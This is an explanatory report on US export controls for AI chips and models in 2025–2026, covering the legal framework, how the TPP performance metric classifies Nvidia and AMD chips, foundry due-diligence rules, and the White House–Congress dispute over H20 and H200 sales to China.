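# Export controls on AI chips and models, and the security disputes between AI firms and the US government, 2025–2026

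## What export controls are and who sets them

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge reach foreign countries or foreign people. The US controls that matter for AI cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and have included advanced AI chips since October 2022. During 2025 and 2026 the US government extended these controls to chips that foreign customers only rent and, for eighteen days in June 2026, to two models made by the AI developer Anthropic. It also pressed AI companies to accept military uses of their models and to submit new models for review. It did so largely through its powers as a buyer and through presidential orders, which have a different legal basis from export controls.

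*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) dates the modern US export control system to 1940, when Congress authorized the President to control exports of military equipment. A 1949 law made the controls comprehensive in peacetime. Later statutes lapsed and were revived. After the last of them expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep dual-use controls in force until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiration date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, exercises most of the powers in ECRA. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

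### Why chips and models count as security goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the official case for controlling AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first put them on the list. According to BIS, China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming, and do the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It was also using AI to monitor its citizens. A hospital or an online retailer might buy the same hardware. BIS added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves commercial technology into the armed forces, makes it hard to tell which items will end up in weapons work. That weakens controls based on what the exporter knows about the buyer more than controls based on the chip's performance, which depend much less on that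 knowledge.

Models raise a similar worry because one that finds software flaws is useful to people who exploit them as well as to people who fix them.

Congress also wrote some restraint into the law. The U.S. Code's chapter *Export Control Reform* (2019) permits controls "only to the extent necessary" for security and foreign policy, and it states that one country's controls generally work less well on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. Much of the argument over AI chips concerns that second point. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, describes one camp that expects controls to push China into building its own chips, and another that expects looser limits on sales to fill the gaps in what Chinese firms can make. China was already pursuing self-reliance before the chip rules, so the first camp has to show that the controls added to that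 effort.

### Training, running, weights and access

A developer trains a model by running vast numbers of calculations on text and other data, typically on thousands of linked chips over weeks or months, and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing per answer, though a service with millions of users still needs many chips. Designers can tailor a chip to either task. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, optimized its H20 chip for inference when it adapted the design for China.

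A model's weights are files, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. A customer with API access instead sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can refuse a request or close the account.

Congress defined an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person. Shipping a chip or sending a file of model weights abroad easily fits that definition. The definition fits poorly when someone in another country rents a chip or queries a model, because that person receives neither the chip nor the weights. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also exclude publicly available software, so they give the government little control over a model whose developer has published the weights.

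BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry, 4E091, specifically for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS removed the entry in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Four questions about one crate

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *General Prohibitions*, a person may export without a license unless the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require one, and only a small share of American exports need one. To find out whether they need a license, exporters work through four questions that BIS sets out in its *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. An American distributor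 that wants to send Nvidia H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai, for example, would work through all four.

The distributor has to find the item's export control classification number (ECCN), its code on the control list. Chips with enough computing power fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, exporters may classify goods themselves or ask the bureau to do it, but a wrong classification does not excuse a missing license. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99.

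Each ECCN carries a reason for control, and the reason and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license. For 3A090 the reason is "regional stability", and exports to China require a license. Sending the crate to the Shanghai company's branch in Frankfurt would also require one. In guidance of May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they also need a license when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

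The distributor checks the cloud company buying the item against lists of restricted parties. If the company is on one, the export may require a further license or be prohibited outright.

Export controls restrict what items are used for. No one may knowingly supply an item for a prohibited use, such as work on nuclear weapons or missiles, and the 2022 rule added certain supercomputers in China to the prohibited uses. The knowledge requirement weakens this restriction. The Congressional Research Service notes that this standard limits firms' liability for the end use of what they sell. The restriction is weaker still when a cloud company is involved, because its customers are the ones using the chips.

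The Shanghai crate needs a license, so the distributor applies to BIS unless the shipment qualifies for a license exception, which is a standing permission for a class of transactions. Other departments help review the application. Congress asked for decisions within about 30 days but didn't make that deadline binding, and it banned fees for processing applications.

The outcome then depends heavily on the policy officials use to review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they begin by assuming they will refuse it. Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), although BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual applications. This policy applied to the H200 until January 2026, when BIS moved some chips bound for China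 and Macau to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The distributor now has a real chance of approval if it meets certain conditions. For example, under the Federal Register text, total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

The 2019 text of ECRA provides for up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for willful violations, such as knowingly exporting without a required license. It also provides for civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

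### Tools that reach further

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Under *License requirements that apply to entities*, BIS can set license requirements and a review policy for each of them. The list became important for AI when BIS used it against the Chinese technology company Huawei and then, in 2023, against Chinese firms in advanced computing and AI. Because the list identifies companies by name, they have an incentive to reorganize. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

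The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. These goods can need a BIS license even when they are shipped from one foreign country to another. BIS expanded the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad, and in 2022 it added versions for advanced computing and supercomputers. The rule is nearly indispensable for controlling AI chips because Nvidia's leading chips are made in Taiwan and can be shipped to China without passing through the United States.

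A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign. BIS exempted deemed exports from the main license requirement of its 2022 chip rule, so they received little attention in AI policy until June 2026, when the order on Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

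BIS can also require a license without issuing a public rule. ECRA allows the Commerce Department to tell a person "individually by specific notice" that an export needs a license, in what is known as an is-informed letter. In May 2025 BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses for sales to China. BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), published by the legal site Just Security, says that this power applies to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and that the June 2026 order was most likely such a letter. The statute appears broader, because its general clause on individual notices has no weapons limit, although a separate clause on services and other support does. What BIS can require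 by private letter therefore depends on which clause, and which of its own regulations, it relies on.

### Who decides

ECRA gives the President the power to control exports. The Commerce Secretary exercises most of that power on the President's behalf, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. BIS keeps the list, handles the licenses and investigates violations, while Homeland Security and the Justice Department handle criminal cases. The White House can also make major decisions itself. For example, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the Congressional Research Service cites reporting that BIS held back new controls during the tariff talks with China earlier that year.

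The Pentagon (the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War) evaluates export license applications that other agencies refer to it. It also buys AI, and procurement law lets it exclude a supplier by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, gathers signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. Neither issues export licenses, but their expertise matters when the government wants to know what a new model could do in a cyberattack.

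Congress holds the constitutional power over foreign commerce and has delegated much of it to the executive branch. The President must notify two committees before amending the EAR, and the leaders of the relevant committees can demand confidential licensing records. Congress has to pass a law to overrule a licensing policy.

Courts have the smallest role. ECRA exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary statutes on rulemaking and judicial review, so BIS doesn't have to seek public comment before it acts, and a company can't use the usual route to have a judge set a rule aside. A company does get a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty. Someone with legal standing can still bring a constitutional challenge, but the Congressional Research Service points out that chip sellers may not want to sue over the terms of a license when a win could leave them without the license. BIS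 can therefore act quickly. Parts of the 2022 chip rule took effect on October 7, six days before the Federal Register published it.

### The chip rules of 2022 to 2024

The October 2022 rule stopped unlicensed sales to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay below the limit. BIS extended the controls to Macau in January 2023. That October, in a second rule also called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it changed how it measured chips so that the controls covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to stay below the new limit. During 2023 the United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, home to major makers of chipmaking machines, to align their controls on that equipment. In October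 2024 BIS opened its program for pre-approved buyers to data centers around the world. In December it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips, applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, and added 140 entities tied to China to the Entity List.

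## How the rules measure a chip

Nvidia built the A800, the H800 and the H20 to stay under numerical limits. The most important number today is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses TPP to decide which chips belong on the control list and which of those it will consider for sale to China.

### Speed multiplied by bit length

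AI chips spend most of their time on one operation: they multiply two numbers and add a third. TPP counts how many of these operations a chip can do in a second and multiplies the count by the size of the numbers. BIS printed the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule of January 2025:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

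MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The factor of 2 is there because data sheets, by industry convention, count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the "TOPS" or "FLOPS" figure that the manufacturer advertises. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. If the chip has several processing units, the results for each are added together.

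By this formula, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Halving the bit length typically doubles a chip's speed, so its TPP stays roughly the same. If the results differ, the highest counts. BIS excludes speed gains from "sparsity", in which the hardware skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia's headline figures often include this gain, which doubles them, so anyone using an Nvidia data sheet has to check whether to halve the number first.

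The rules use a second measure alongside TPP:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and BIS measures its area in square millimeters. It counts only logic dies, not memory, and only those with "non-planar" transistors. These transistors stand up from the silicon surface, and all leading manufacturing processes use them. Without a density limit, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a modest TPP, and the buyer could link them together.

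### Where the lines fall

Entry 3A090 on the control list has an upper band and a lower one. These are the thresholds in a correction that BIS published under the same title in February 2025:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

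Data-center chips in the lower band can qualify for license exceptions. A chip not designed or marketed for data centers, such as a gaming chip, falls outside both bands if its TPP is below 4,800. Entry 4A090, which covers computers that contain 3A090 chips, has no thresholds of its own. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau, with a separate, much higher threshold. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips that do not meet both limits still face the presumption of denial.

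### Working out three Nvidia chips

Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, without sparsity. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 line. The die measures about 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. That is about 9 percent below the 3.2 that would have put the chip in the lower band. The H20 therefore falls outside 3A090 altogether.

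For the H200, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. This result is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so the H200 is in the upper band whatever its density. The result is also below 21,000, and the chip's bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is below 6,500, so the H200 qualifies for case-by-case review.

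Nvidia lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, again with sparsity, for a system of eight B200s, which belong to its newer Blackwell generation. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity and dividing by eight chips gives 4,500 per chip. Multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 36,000. The B200 exceeds the January 2026 limits on both TPP and bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3A090 | January 2026 line |
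|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | outside | below both limits |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | upper band | below both limits |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | upper band | below both limits |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | upper band | above both limits |

The figures for the MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, come from *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-center company Introl. The chip is only 1 percent below the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS named it in the rule together with the H200, so officials probably chose the limit with the MI325X in mind.

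### Why a weak chip can be useful

The article *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. That is about right for TPP, where the ratio is 6.7. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, which often matters more than TPP for running models.

A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, or all the weights about 57 times, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second. On an H200, the same user gets at most 69. The H200's greater arithmetic capacity makes no difference here, because even the H20 would be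 using less than 3 percent of its own.

That example makes the H20 look better than it usually would, because operators rarely serve one user at a time. They process many requests together and read the weights once for all of them, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users but the reading of the weights does not. On the same rough figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 206 on the H200. (This leaves out each conversation's own memory, which the chip must also read.) Training requires far more arithmetic per byte read, so the H20 is weak at it.

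Bandwidth is useful in training too. The think tank IAPS points out in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that more of it lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. It also helps with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token but must keep all of them in memory.

### Building to the limit

The October 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it reached two limits: 4,800 on a measure much like TPP, and 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it 4,992 (312 × 16) on the first measure. The A800 has slower links and reached only the first limit.

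BIS then learned that chips just outside the rule could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it replaced the old conditions with the two simpler bands, which have no test of link speed. Slower links no longer kept a chip outside the rule, so Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed and left its memory fast. The H20's large die also kept it below the density limit of 3.2, which it would have reached with the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimeters or less.

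This time BIS responded with a letter instead of changing the formula. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip matching the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The published rules for selling finished AI chips to China did not include bandwidth until January 2026.

Nvidia did something similar with gaming chips, which only have to score below 4,800. For the RTX 5090 D, a graphics card for the Chinese market, it advertises 2,375 trillion operations per second using 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Halving that figure to remove the effect of sparsity, then multiplying by 4 for the bit length, gives a score of 4,750.

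The January 2026 policy makes this kind of engineering harder. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and it caps exports to China at a proportion of US sales, so a designer can't simply produce a China-only chip with a TPP of 20,999. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. BIS defined memory bandwidth to include memory outside the chip's package, so moving some memory elsewhere on the board doesn't lower the figure.

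### What one number leaves out

TPP measures the theoretical peak performance of a single chip. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the chips waiting for each other. The 2022 rule took link speed into account, but the 2023 rule dropped it. The A800 gave regulators a reason to do so, since buyers could put up with its slower links, but TPP does not measure how well a chip works in a large cluster.

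The rules also leave out software. BIS uses the highest speed a manufacturer claims, but how much of that speed a developer gets depends on the programs that divide up the work. Two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently if only one has mature software. It is hard to see how a regulation could measure this, because software improves after a chip is sold.

Low-precision arithmetic is a subtler problem. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, it counts one 16-bit operation the same as four 4-bit operations. That is fair if the user needs the precision, but if a model works almost as well with 4-bit weights, a chip that is fast at 4 bits does up to four times as many useful operations as a 16-bit chip with the same TPP. As developers learn to use shorter numbers, a fixed TPP limit allows more AI work.

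The number of chips may matter more than any of these measures, since a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this needs more power and wiring. BIS has started to add up TPP across chips. It measures the cap on China sales partly in total TPP, and its November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad applies above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H200s, based on Morrison Foerster's figure for the threshold.

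Most alternatives to TPP would add other measures to it. The obvious addition is a limit on memory bandwidth, which would have covered the H20 in 2023. BIS already asks applicants for the January 2026 review to supply a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, so it has the data for a fuller test. A combined score would be harder to game, but it would need a weight for each measure, and the right weights differ between training and running models and change as models change.

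Regulators have practical reasons to prefer a simple measure. Exporters classify their own goods, and with TPP they can do so from a data sheet. An outside laboratory can check the result. Other governments can adopt the same figure, which already mattered when the controls covered ordinary computers. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS replaced one single-number measure of computer speed with another because the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change. Adding a second limit, on bandwidth, keeps most of these advantages, and the history of the H20 is a good reason to have one, but limiting every feature that matters would lose them.

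### What foundries must presume

Even a simple number is useful only if someone reports it honestly. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design, and it often can't tell how fast they will be. BIS noted in January 2025 that contracts can bar a foundry from analyzing a customer's design files, and that performance can't readily be determined from them. A customer might understate the performance, or order a die that looks harmless and have another company package several of them into one powerful product.

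Starting in October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. The January 2025 Foundry Due Diligence Rule therefore relies on features the foundry can check. If a logic chip is made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. Outside companies that package and test chips must presume the same. Because the presumption covers many ordinary chips, BIS provided three ways to rebut it.

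The simplest is a statement from a designer BIS trusts, giving the chip's TPP and performance density. BIS initially named 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Others count as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS. From April 13, 2026, an authorized designer would have needed an application for approval on file, and its authorized status would have lapsed 180 days after it applied. In April 2026, BIS moved the April 13 date to December 31, according to the Federal Register.

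A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, can instead attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packaging company can do the same, and BIS approved 24 of them. For products without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. (The text gives no separate figure for 2028.)

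The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number its process can fit on a square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, any single die smaller than 300 square millimeters passes. The estimate may be far too high, but in close cases the company can use design software to get a better one.

Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP. The H20, for example, falls just outside 3A090 on performance, yet its die has about 80 billion transistors. An unknown designer with the same chip would fail the transistor test, while Nvidia only has to supply the data sheet.

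For much of 2025, it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the rule. In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide license requirement was closely tied to the foundry presumption. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He wrote that the announcement left it unclear whether foundries like Taiwan's TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. Huawei had already obtained dies through exports of that kind.

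In November 2026, BIS kept the presumption but reduced the ways to rebut it for designers in places where advanced chips need a license (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the transistor count no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country in the restricted groups, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Neither the foundry nor an approved packager can use the count to clear such a chip, so the only remaining way to rebut the presumption is the statement from an approved or authorized designer.

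The change targets Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and have them made in Korea or Taiwan. It also affects small designers that have nothing to do with AI. Under the old rule, a Malaysian start-up with a 10-billion-transistor chip could rely on its foundry's count. Now the foundry has to treat the chip as a data-center AI chip unless the start-up has approved status, which BIS grants mainly on a record of compliance that a new company doesn't have. 이 writes that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the routes BIS closed to these countries, and that six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung.

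## Chip sales to China and the fight between the White House and Congress

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then moved to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. It made each change without Congress. By December 2026, members of both parties had added a measure to the annual defense bill that would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China and give Congress a say over others.

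### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia that the H20, a chip the company had designed for China, needed a license. Nvidia had a large stock of H20s, and that month it warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for chips it no longer expected to sell and parts it had promised to buy. The actual charge for the quarter was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s. Its competitor AMD, which sold a comparable chip in China called the MI308, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

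The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the change as a break with the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable, and says the administration was using them as a flexible tool of trade policy.

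In August, Trump said he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China in return for permission to sell the chips, and had settled for 15. AMD accepted the same share for the MI308. Nvidia reported in its next quarterly filing that BIS had granted some licenses and that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent or more of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under the licenses, so it owed nothing.

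No public text stated who had to pay, when, or what would happen to a company that didn't, so it is hard to call the revenue-sharing arrangement a policy in the usual sense. Chinese officials also told companies not to buy the H20, which left little revenue to share.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The government would receive 25 percent, which a law-firm note on JD Supra describes as a fee. The note adds that the announcement also covered AMD's MI325X. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

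The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the announcement in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Applicants must make several certifications to get case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an American third party, and checks on the buyer's customers and on remote access. According to the BIS press release, the tests must verify the chip's performance and security, and the Chinese purchaser must have its own export compliance procedures.

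The supply certification is meant to stop Chinese orders from delaying American ones. Testing is meant to catch chips that are faster than their data sheets state. The customer checks matter because many likely buyers are cloud companies, whose own customers could include the Chinese military or its contractors.

An American laboratory can test a chip before it is exported, but what happens to the chip in China is much harder to check. According to Khawam, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges". Buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. Khawam also notes that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military, and that the Pentagon lists one of them, Tencent, as a "Chinese Military Company".

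The cap on volume is easier to enforce, since the sellers know how many chips they have shipped. It is also generous. Khawam calculates that half of American sales comes to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. If Chinese buyers used the whole allowance, they would have about three times as much new computing power as domestic production alone could provide. Khawam says this would be enough to train models that match or exceed the American frontier systems of the time.

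Lutnick defended the terms before Congress in February 2026 and said that Nvidia "must live with" them.

### How the 25 percent charge works

The money comes from an import tariff, which applies to chips bound for China because the January rule requires them to pass through the United States first.

The rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers within China. Chips also have to pass a test in an American laboratory. In practice, an Nvidia chip going from Taiwan to Shanghai has to enter the United States first.

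When a chip bound for China enters the United States for testing, the importer owes 25 percent of its declared value. The administration imposed this tariff in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the President to restrict imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says the tariff increase happened in parallel with the licensing rule and applies to chips with the same performance thresholds. Once the importer pays the duty and the chip passes the test, it can leave for China under its BIS license.

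A tariff and a share of revenue produce different payments. Suppose an H200 enters the United States with a declared value of $30,000 and Nvidia sells it to a Chinese company for $40,000 (both figures are invented). The tariff is 25 percent of the declared value, or $7,500, which is just under 19 percent of the sale price. The August 2025 arrangement would have taken 15 percent of the sale price, or $6,000. The importer pays the tariff even if the sale later falls through, and Nvidia can try to recover the cost by charging the buyer more.

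The government normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that later leave the country, a practice called drawback, so a tariff on chips in transit raises little money unless the government withholds the refund. The administration exempted chips imported for American data centers and some other uses, which left shipments to China as the tariff's main target.

### Can the government charge for exports?

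The Constitution says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Congress cannot authorize such a tax, so a President acting under a statute cannot impose one either.

The Supreme Court has allowed the government to charge exporters for services, but it looks closely at how those charges are calculated. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports set at 0.125 percent of the cargo's value, reasoning that value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor and that the charge was therefore a tax. By the same reasoning, the 15 percent share of H20 revenue looks like a tax, because reviewing an application for $1 billion worth of chips doesn't cost the government ten times as much as reviewing one for $100 million.

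The 15 percent payment may also conflict with the ban on application fees in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). If Nvidia could get a license only by promising to pay, the payment looks a lot like a fee for the license.

The administration didn't offer a detailed legal defense in August 2025, when the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to the payments, and the government could argue, though perhaps not strongly, that it was sharing in the proceeds of a sale it had every right to refuse. It could also argue that H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China were never "exported from any State".

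The tariff answers both objections better. The constitutional ban applies to exports, and Customs collects the 25 percent on an import. The payment is also separate from the BIS application, so it is harder to describe as a license fee. But routing the chips through the United States weakens one of the government's earlier arguments, since they now leave from an American state. Khawam notes that critics have also questioned the tariff's legality. A court that considered the tariff's effect and purpose would see a duty that falls mainly on goods going to China, imposed to carry out a promise that the government would receive 25 percent of those sales. The use of Section 232 is also questionable, because the law is meant to protect the country from harmful imports, and chips that stay only long enough to be tested hardly compete with American products.

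A court may never decide the matter, because the companies best placed to sue want the licenses.

### What reached China

The first H200 sales went slowly. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities for Chinese customers but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them. Khawam, writing in early March, found that strict American licensing terms had delayed shipments. Beijing had given large technology companies conditional approval to buy, but was reportedly also requiring them to buy domestic chips.

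Chinese firms had expressed interest in millions of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, but each sale needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and both were using that permission as leverage. Later sales totals are hard to establish because BIS keeps license records confidential, so the public relies largely on what chipmakers disclose.

The change in policy was large from the start but involved little money early on. Nvidia had made no H20 payments under the 15 percent arrangement when it described the terms in August 2025, and the H200 had produced no revenue by late February 2026.

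### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI and cryptocurrency when the policy changed, made the main strategic argument for allowing the sales. He argued that the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese companies if they build their AI systems on American chips. If it cuts them off, he said, they have to buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers, whose products then improve with the extra money and use.

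This argument is more plausible for chips than for most goods because developers write software for a particular kind of chip, and moving it to another takes time and money. A Chinese laboratory that has spent years building on Nvidia's software has a reason to keep buying Nvidia chips even after a domestic alternative appears. BIS made a version of the argument when it issued the January rule. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

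Chipmakers also argue that sales in China help pay for new generations of chips, each of which costs billions of dollars to design. Under restrictions, they say, that revenue goes to competitors, who will spend it on their own research. The Treasury also gains from the tariff.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The second principle allows for limits on what China can buy, so the dispute is about how far behind China should be kept.

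The argument's weak point is its assumption that Chinese dependence would last. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that China would import Nvidia chips to catch up but would stay committed to independent innovation. He may have been speaking partly for effect. But China's instruction to avoid the H20 and the reported requirement to buy domestic chips fit what he said, and a government that can direct purchases can limit how dependent its companies become.

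### The case against

Opponents of the sales point first to China's shortage of computing power. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that prevents China from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese developers have said similar things. Alibaba's top AI scientist saw at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and gave the lack of computing power as the main reason. If that is right, selling the H200 to China eases the main constraint on its AI development.

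American supply is also limited. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that American firms shouldn't have to wait in line behind customers in countries of concern. Limited supply weakens the argument that sales to China fund research, because if Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a sale to China replaces another sale and adds little revenue. The argument is strongest when there is spare capacity, which the January rule's supply certification is meant to ensure.

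The third concern is military use, given China's policy of military-civil fusion. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, argued that no policy that allows chip sales to China can be workable, enforceable and safe at once. He would ban all AI chip exports to China.

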